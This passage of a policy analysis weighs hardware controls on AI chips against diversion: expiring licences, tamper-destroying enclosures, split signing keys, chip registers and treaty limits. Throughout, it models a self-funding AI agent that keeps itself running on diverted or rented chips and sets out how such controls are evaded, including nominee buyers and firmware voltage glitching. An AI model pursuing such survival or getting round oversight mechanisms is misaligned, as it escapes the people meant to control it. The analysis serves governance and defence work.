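where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected revenue at full speed and $C_{\text{op}}$ its operating cost. At 20% speed, its full-speed revenue would have to be at least five times its costs, and at 1% speed, 100 times. The agent could switch to a smaller model. Ma and Forzani count that as a success, because a smaller model is less capable, though it might still earn enough to survive.

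Their paper leaves it to others to identify which AI systems to slow. The trigger could be a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in understanding what happens inside AI models. It could also be a signed message from a trusted authority, but whoever holds the chip could block it like any other remote command.

Ma and Forzani also question an assumption behind the human-only key. Ordinary access control relies on an accountable human starting every process on a computer, so authorising the user is enough to show that the process is legitimate. This no longer holds once AI acts on its own, because an agent's aims may differ from those of the honest person who launched it. A verified human could renew every licence in good faith while the agent misused its permissions. This is a good reason to want a control that works while the chip is running, but someone still has to notice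 the misuse.

### Enclosures that destroy the chip

The Princeton team assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, but someone who has a diverted chip might try to. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that would detect the attempt and permanently disable the chip. The enclosure is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a small extra processor checks that the AI chip follows agreed rules.

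A fine conductive mesh runs through the enclosure's walls, and sensors measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery keeps them working when the chip is unplugged. If they detect tampering, the enclosure could destroy the chip in one of three ways:

- Charged capacitors send a damaging voltage through important parts. This could be added to existing designs.
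- Antifuses throughout the chip make permanent connections that stop it from working. Designers would have to build these in from the start.
- A small charge of nanothermite, which burns very hot, destroys the chip physically. This is the most experimental option.

Similar enclosures already protect specialised cryptographic processors. In April 2025, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines had the top rating under a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a nation state probably could.

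AI chips are harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the walls, and technicians couldn't open the enclosure for repairs. Enclosing a whole rack would be simpler to design, but a false alarm could destroy 72 chips, worth about $2.2 million at $30,000 each.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a simpler version, which only leaves evidence of tampering, could be ready in one to three years. Their complete system could take two to four years if it fits easily into existing hardware. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, after which industry would complete the development. Ansari is more cautious, and in April 2026 rated hardware off-switches and remote disabling as plausible but without working prototypes. He cites an estimate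 of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years for the chips to become widespread.

An enclosure mainly protects the other locks. If a nominee hands over an intact chip, nothing triggers the sensors.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025).

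In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on Nvidia's blog in August, Reber denied that the company's chips have kill switches and argued that they never should. He said a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He also cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber says the government's access undermined users' confidence.

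This argument is strong against a remote shutdown command, because anyone who stole the signing key could shut down chips around the world. It is weaker against licences that expire on the chip, because those chips accept only permission to run. A thief with the key could keep diverted chips running but couldn't turn anyone's off. An attacker could still stop every chip by blocking the licensing service for longer than the current licences last. Licences that last for days, as Petrie suggests, would make this harder.

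Reber objects particularly to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. Publishing the design would deal with the secrecy, and IFP argues that outsiders need to be able to inspect it for hidden flaws. Petrie and Aarne suggest having processors from three manufacturers vote on each decision, so that one compromised processor can't decide alone. But the owner still has no real choice if every new chip has the lock.

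Supporters of the Chip Security Act say they don't want a kill switch either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that software for location checks couldn't slow or stop a chip, and that the owner would control it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that mandatory security mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. It also points out that an earlier version of the bill would have required the government to assess further mechanisms, including kill switches. Opponents therefore had some reason to see location checks as a first step toward kill switches, although Huizenga's later version says it doesn't direct the government to require one.

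### Stolen keys and government pressure

Dividing the power to sign licences among several parties makes theft harder, but it can make accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance in a given year of losing its key to a thief, and a separate 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If the signers' problems are independent, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that renewals stop |
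|---|---|---|
| One, from a single signer | 5% | 5% |
| Any four of six | 0.009% | 0.2% |
| All six | Almost 0 | 26% |

Foster's example of four signers out of six does well on both counts. But any three signers could stop renewals by refusing together, and allied governments might well do so if the same powerful country pressured them. Ansari found no prototype of a similar system for approving large training runs, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signer doesn't respond.

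If thieves got enough keys, the authoriser couldn't simply replace them, because the matching public keys are part of the chips' circuits. With Petrie's separate keys for each batch, stealing one batch's keys would unlock only that batch.

Governments could also misuse the system openly. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone who imports their chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, can inspect nuclear facilities but can't switch them off remotely. At home, a government could refuse licences to universities or political opponents, and Ansari warns that controls on compute could be used to suppress academic and open-source research.

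Petrie and Aarne suggest a minimum level of performance that nobody can take away. This would protect legitimate users from a complete shutdown, but it would protect diverters too. At a minimum of 20%, a cluster of 10,000 diverted chips would still do the work of 2,000. At 1% it would do the work of 100, but a university would have little use for such slow chips. Developers also couldn't fix a security flaw in the guaranteed minimum without the users' cooperation.

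### Hospitals, laboratories and appeals

Reber notes that CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar use Nvidia's processors. A scheme limited to data-centre chips would probably not affect most of those machines, but a hospital may also send its scans to a data centre for analysis. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of the holders flagged by a test were innocent, so automatic shutdowns could easily interrupt medical work.

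A power cut could have the same effect, because every chip in Petrie's main design would need a new licence when the power came back. With the variant that allows licences to be signed in advance, a hospital could keep a few days' supply on site.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls the issuing of licences mainly a policy question, so an appeals process would have to come from the law that set up the scheme. The following steps are a reconstruction of how one could work:

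1. The authoriser tells the holder what it suspects and replaces weekly licences with daily ones. The chips keep running, but the authoriser can now stop them within about a day.
2. If the holder has no good explanation, the authoriser slows the chips. Hospitals and other essential services keep full speed unless there is strong evidence against them.
3. The holder can appeal to a body that doesn't run the licensing system. If it misses a fixed deadline, normal licences resume.
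4. The authoriser stops renewing only after losing no appeal, or immediately if an agent is attacking other systems or copying itself.

Holders whose chips are wrongly stopped should also receive compensation. Someone with a server of eight H100s would lose about $4,400 of computing in a week at September's rent. Paying that to all 19,800 innocent holders in the earlier example would cost about $87 million, which would give the authoriser a strong reason to check its evidence before stopping any chips. Money couldn't fully compensate a patient whose diagnosis came too late, so essential services would need to be able to get an emergency licence within minutes.

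### Chips already sold

The new hardware locks would not affect chips that people already own. A firmware update could add licences to some of them, but a diverter has no reason to install it. Petrie and Aarne also describe how an attacker with physical access could make a chip accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the firmware's signature.

The number of unlocked chips is growing quickly. The world had the equivalent of perhaps 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI research that found Nvidia's installed computing power doubling every ten months, and they estimate that adding locks to all the leading designs might take one to four years. If work started now and the total stock of AI chips kept growing at Nvidia's rate, the unlocked stock would reach about 84 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, or a billion by the end of 2030.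 The 2030 figure is probably too high, because electricity supply may slow growth before then.

Once every new chip had a lock, the unlocked share would fall as the total grew. If nobody retired any chips and the total doubled every $m$ months, the unlocked share after $t$ months would be

$$u = 2^{-t/m}$$

| Time after all new chips have locks | Unlocked share if the total doubles every 10 months | Unlocked share if it doubles every 20 months |
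|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 66% |
| 3 years | 8% | 29% |
| 5 years | 2% | 13% |

Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that locked chips would displace unlocked ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began work. If manufacturers began now, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. But a self-funding agent doesn't need the newest chips. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and its rental price was still rising in September 2026.

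An old chip is worth running while it earns more than its electricity costs. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly one kilowatt, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its rent of $3.28 an hour would have to halve about five times to fall that low. That would take five years if rents halved every year, or ten if they halved every two years. Some chips would fail sooner, and higher electricity prices or repair costs would shorten the period.

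If sales of unlocked chips ended between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, and the final chips lasted equally long, they would stay useful until between 2032 and 2040. Even if owners had scrapped 99.9% of the 84 million H100-equivalents by then, the remaining 84,000 would be enough to run thousands of agents on ten chips each.

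## How the parts would work together, and how registering data centres compares

Even a chip with a lock keeps running until someone learns of a diversion, confirms it and refuses the next licence. The following sequence is reconstructed from parts that exist separately.

### One batch, from sale to reward

Suppose an operator pays 100 nominees to buy eight chips each, for a total of 800 chips costing $24 million. The seller checks the nominees' personhood credentials, which are all genuine. The authoriser records each chip's serial number beside its holder's public key and keeps the holder's name in a sealed file. The operator puts all 800 chips in one building and rents them out, and the nominees approve weekly licences whenever the operator asks.

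Every three months, the authoriser sends each holder a list of the chips in their name. One nominee, who thought she had signed up for a rebate, reads the first list and reports it.

| Step | Who acts | Time taken | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale and registration | Seller and authoriser | Same day | 0 |
| Tip | A nominee | 90 days | 90 |
| Credibility check | Enforcement agency | 60 days | 150 |
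| Corroboration | Investigators and banks | 30 days | 180 |
| Decision to slow the chips | Authoriser and a second body | 7 days | 187 |
| Last full-speed licences run out | Automatic | Half a day on average | 187.5 |
| Appeal | Independent tribunal | 30 days | 217.5 |
| Authoriser stops renewing | Authoriser | Half a day on average | 218 |
| Fine and reward | Court and enforcement agency | A year or more | After 583 |

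The 60 days come from the Senate's whistleblower bill. The other times are assumptions.

Investigators find out who paid for the chips, ask nominees when they last saw their chips, and visit the building. The informant knows about only eight chips, but payments from the same source lead to the other 99 nominees, and the register lists the serial numbers of their 792 chips. Once the tip looks credible, the authoriser replaces weekly licences with daily ones, so the chips slow down soon after the decision. They stay slow during the appeal and return to full speed if the tribunal sides with the holders.

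By then each chip has run at full speed for 4,500 hours. At $2 an hour, it has earned $9,000, less than a third of its price. The operator has lost $16.8 million on the batch, not counting the cost of nominees and electricity. If a court fines the operator $24 million and the agency collects half, an award of 10% to 30% of the amount collected would be $1.2 million to $3.6 million.

However, a tip within 90 days is optimistic. At the earlier illustrative rate of one person in 200 reporting each year, 100 nominees would produce a tip about once every two years. The chips would run for about 828 days on average and earn roughly $39,700 each, so the operator would make a profit. Tips alone are too slow for a ring of this size. A location check precise enough to place all 800 chips in one building could start the same process within weeks.

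Officials could also work faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much shorter deadlines for governments that suspect one another of cheating. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, five days to explain itself and, if the parties approved an inspection, 24 hours to open the site. If a domestic agency spent five days assessing credibility and one day on corroboration, the official steps before the slowdown would take 13.5 days instead of 97.5. The shorter process would cost the operator about $4,000 a chip in lost rent, but it would leave investigators little time to clear an innocent holder.

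### When one part is missing

Without a way to disable the chips, investigators could prove the diversion and the batch would still earn $38,400 a day. A court can order the operator to switch the chips off, but only if it can find the operator. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed, for example, did not let anyone stop the 50,000 missing chips.

If an authoriser could disable chips but had no investigators, it would have to act on automated tests. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the holders those tests flagged were innocent.

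If no court can fine the operator, the government has to fund the rewards from its own budget or by selling the seized chips.

All of this also depends on the register, because without it the authoriser wouldn't know which chips to refuse after a tip about a person. This link between buyers and chips may be the most useful result of checking buyers. A nominee can pass the check and lie about who will use the chips, but the register still connects the nominee's name to eight serial numbers. A register of companies could provide the same link, as long as it listed every chip.

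### When diversion stops paying

A $30,000 chip that rents for $2 an hour earns about $1,460 a month and takes 20.5 months to repay its price, ignoring power. In general, if a chip costs $p$ and earns $r$ an hour, the break-even time in months is

$$T = \frac{p}{730\,r}$$

because a month has about 730 hours. If cut-off comes sooner than this on average, commercial diversion loses money.

Two dollars an hour is below the market rate, but someone who has to avoid ordinary customers would probably accept a discount. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. A year earlier, one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026)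 found H100s listed for sale at $25,000 to $35,000 in July.

| Hourly rent | Months to repay $25,000 | Months to repay $30,000 | Months to repay $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 20.1 | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| $2.00 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| $2.74 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| $3.53 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 13.6 |

Electricity at 10 cents an hour would add about a month to the break-even time in the $2 case. If the diverter found customers only 70% of the time, a $30,000 chip would take 29 months to break even. A shortage shortens the break-even time. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, as 정 reported, and that rise alone cut the time for a $30,000 chip from 15.3 months to 12.5. Regulators would have to act fastest when chips are scarce, which is also when people most want to divert them.

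The average has to include chips that nobody ever catches. Suppose the authoriser cuts off a share $s$ of diverted chips after six months, and the rest run for five years. With a fine $F$ for each chip cut off, the expected profit per chip is

$$\text{profit} = 730\,r\,[\,6s + 60(1-s)\,] - p - sF$$

At $2 an hour and $30,000 a chip, the results are:

| Share cut off | Average months running | Average earnings per chip | Fine per cut-off chip that removes the profit |
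|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.5 | $67,900 | $151,600 |
| 50% | 33 | $48,200 | $36,400 |
| 75% | 19.5 | $28,500 | None |

The first row may be the most realistic, since Epoch AI assumed a median detection rate of about 25% for chip smuggling. The fine would have to be about five times the price of the chip, and the government would have to collect all of it. Without fines, the authoriser would need to cut off at least 73% of diverted chips within six months. These figures assume that rents stay level for five years. If rents fell, smaller fines would be enough, but at October's rent of $2.74, a fine of about $12,000 would be needed even if the authoriser cut off 75% of diverted chips.

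A diverter who resells the chip immediately gets paid before any cut-off, but buyers would soon take the risk into account. A commercial buyer who expects only six months of use from a chip that earns $1,460 a month should pay no more than about $8,800 for it.

None of this deters a buyer who wants one large training run. Suppose a buyer diverts 10,000 chips for three months of training. The chips cost $300 million, while renting the same capacity at $2 per chip per hour would cost $43.8 million. If every chip stopped working the day after the run ended, the buyer would have paid about seven times the rental price but would still have the model. A government or company that can't legally rent so many chips might think it worth the money.

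So the cut-off has to come during the run, preferably early. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a buyer cut off after two months would still have two-thirds of the computing done.

With a limit of eight chips per person, this cluster needs 1,250 nominees. At one report per 200 people a year, the first tip would arrive after about 58 days on average. If the official steps took 97.5 days, the chips could not be slowed before day 90. If the steps took 13.5 days, the chance of slowing the chips by then would be about 73%, assuming nominees decide independently whether to report. If the buyer is a company where only five managers know the truth, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Regulators would then need other evidence, such as the regular rise and fall in power use that a large training run produces.

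A self-funding AI agent's finances would be closer to those of a commercial diverter. Ten chips would cost it $300,000 and earn $87,600 in six months, so it would be $212,400 short if the chips were cut off at that point. An agent that expected this would rent chips instead, because it would have no capital to lose. Enforcement against diverted hardware would push agents towards cloud providers, where customer checks matter more than locks.

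### Plan A's registered sites

Governments could also control where AI chips are and how many are kept together, without checking whether each buyer is human. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes one such scenario, called Plan A. In it, the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

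Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and power use, then move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each country's auditors could inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.

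His later Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the duties this would create. Factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to resist cyberattacks and publish basic facts about their training runs. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Until that is ready, they would have cruder kill switches.

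The plan estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be about 240,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 24,000 agents with ten chips each. Missing that many chips may be tolerable in a plan to delay superintelligence, but it would be a serious failure for a rule against agents that no one is responsible for.

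A personhood test would add little to Plan A's control of buyers. A customer such as Google would already have to register, and the halt mechanism would work regardless of who held the chips. Naming a responsible officer would give prosecutors someone to charge. The test would be more useful for checking people who rent capacity inside a whitesite, where auditors can check the program but not who is responsible for it.

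### Sixteen chips, or eight

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It too depends on the United States and China, but it sets a size at which monitoring begins. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000) would have to be in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them or are networked to work together.

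Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register with serial numbers where available, which they would then update at least every 90 days. To transfer any chips, they would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips, but a small laboratory might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

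The number 16 comes from the treaty's limits on training, which would ban new runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Running at half their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one. Anyone using undeclared chips could do some training, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

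Smaller clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They considered requiring every sale of an H100-class chip to be registered but left this out, because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters.

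A personhood test could add most here, because the treaty limits the size of a cluster but not how many small clusters one owner may have. An agent with ten chips would be below the threshold, and 100 unconnected copies of it in different places might be too. A per-person limit on sales would force whoever was buying for them to find more people, and it would create a record of the sales before the chips were dispersed. Buyers could still get round the limit by paying nominees, at the modest prices estimated earlier.

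The treaty protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, but it doesn't pay them. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option, but warn that countries may see it as paying their citizens to betray them. The United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, because the council that approves inspections would at first consist of those two countries and would need both to agree.

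*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per individual. It argues that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high could kill everyone. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few private owners.

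Because this limit applies to people, officials would need a way to tell whether two buyers are the same person. A personhood credential that gives each person one purchase code to use with every seller would do that.

Any fixed limit on chips weakens as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the smallest cluster governments need to monitor would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. The treaty therefore also bans research that would speed this up. A human-only key that allowed eight chips per person would have the same problem, because each holder's eight chips could do more every year.

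### Customer checks in the January 2026 rule

The export rule that requires cloud customer checks for certain chips sold to China took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS used to presume that it would deny licences to export these to China and Macau. It now considers each application individually if the exporter meets conditions that include these:

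- An American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests chips from every shipment, though it may test a sample.
- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau is no more than 50% of what American customers have received from the same product.
- The exporter describes the physical security at the receiving site and how the recipient will check its own customers.
- The exporter lists intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other named places, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.
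- Cloud providers that receive the chips don't pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

Astral Codex Ten cites these conditions as evidence that the government had already introduced stricter chip controls than many critics of Plan A realised. The post makes them sound broader than they are, because they apply only to exporters who want this licence. A buyer in Ohio or Germany doesn't have to meet them. BIS can refuse the licence before the chips leave, but the rule includes no way to stop a chip afterwards.

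An anonymous personhood credential would be less useful to BIS than the checks it already requires. BIS wants to know where a remote user is based and who owns the company, and the credential is designed to hide such facts. Requiring a named person to be responsible for each remote account would help somewhat, mainly by exposing accounts that no real person is responsible for.

The rules treat the three diverters from the earlier examples very differently:

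| Rule | Agent with ten chips | 800 chips in one building | Three-month run on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Illegal outside a licensed site, but hard to find | Illegal outside a licensed site | Illegal outside a licensed site |
| 2025 draft treaty | Allowed without monitoring | Must be in a declared site | Banned, at nearly 80 times the training limit |
| Eight-chip limit | Two chips too many, unless monitored | Too many, unless monitored | Too many, unless monitored |
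| January 2026 export rule | Not covered unless exported to China or Macau | Same | Same |
| Human-only key, eight chips per person | Needs two willing people | Needs 100 willing people | Needs 1,250 willing people |

Rules about sites suit large training runs, which need a big building and a lot of power. Only the eight-chip limit and the human-only key do much to constrain someone buying ten chips, and two people working together can get past either.

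### Halt powers as weapons

Critics of Plan A object that a power to halt chips for safety could also be used as a weapon. If the United States and China could stop each other's data centres, either could do so over a trade dispute. The country whose economy relied less on AI might even gain from a shutdown on both sides. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show when missiles have been launched. Nothing would warn as clearly that AI is getting out of control, so leaders would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The plan also lacks an agreed procedure for settling disputes before either side shuts down the other's data centres. Its authors reply that even a loosely organised agreement would be better than the present situation, and they have invited better designs.

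The draft treaty reduces this danger by giving the joint council the power to disable chips. Neither country could use that power alone, but each could protect its own violators by refusing to agree.

A register of human holders would allow much smaller steps, such as slowing one operator's 800 chips. That makes a confrontation between countries less likely, but it could make it easier for a government to abuse its power at home. If a government quietly refused to renew a newspaper's eight chips, few people outside the newspaper would know, whereas everybody would notice if it halted every chip in the country. An independent appeal would therefore matter more under a human-only scheme than under one that can only stop whole data centres.

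### Home computers and the right to compute

Some readers of Alexander's posts fear that chip rules will eventually reach their home computers. They point out that graphics and AI both rely on linear algebra, so a chip that can't do AI may not be useful for much else. Some of them run old server hardware at home and expect today's expensive chips to become affordable.

Astral Codex Ten replies that an H100 costs $40,000, so no cheaper device contains one. Linking many small chips is also very inefficient. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Under the plan, restrictions on consumer hardware would be considered only if production were on course to reach about twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven boom. Governments might then cap and tax ordinary chips, or chipmakers might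 redesign them so they couldn't train AI.

This answer works well for people with laptops, but less well for people who buy retired servers. If the price of a $30,000 chip halved every two years, it would cost less than $2,000 after eight years, and a hobbyist could reasonably want one. Neither the draft treaty nor the eight-chip limit would restrict that hobbyist, but a human-only key would, because even the owner of a single chip would have to prove personhood and keep renewing a licence.

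Supporters of a "right to compute" want laws against this kind of restriction. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for American states, would allow limits on the lawful private use of computing only if they were "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. That interest must also be one the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The bill defines computing resources broadly, to cover hardware, software, algorithms and cloud services.

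A state that adopted this law would find a human-only key hard to defend. The owner of a single chip could argue that registering large data centres would be less restrictive and still cover most of the world's computing power. The state would then have to show that small clusters were dangerous enough to justify checking everyone. But the bill binds only state and local governments, so it wouldn't stop Congress from creating such a scheme.

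Alexander's broader reply is that governments already regulate many industries this way without becoming police states. He compares Plan A with the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can see. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, but the rules mean more forms for doctors and patients, missed prescriptions when something goes wrong, and occasional shortages. He also acknowledges that outright drug bans led to no-knock raids and helped create cartels.

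He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance to the 95th. This is a rough judgement, as his own estimate was from the 40th to the 75th and a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. Official paperwork estimates don't help much either. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the January rule to add 100 licence applications a year but only 28.3 hours of work, or 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include describing a data centre's security and customers.

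The comparison with medicines works best for factories and large data centres, which are few and already employ compliance staff. Under a human-only key, individual chip holders would be more like patients. A lost security key or late renewal would stop someone's work, just as a missing form delays a prescription, and a scheme with a million holders would face such problems every day.
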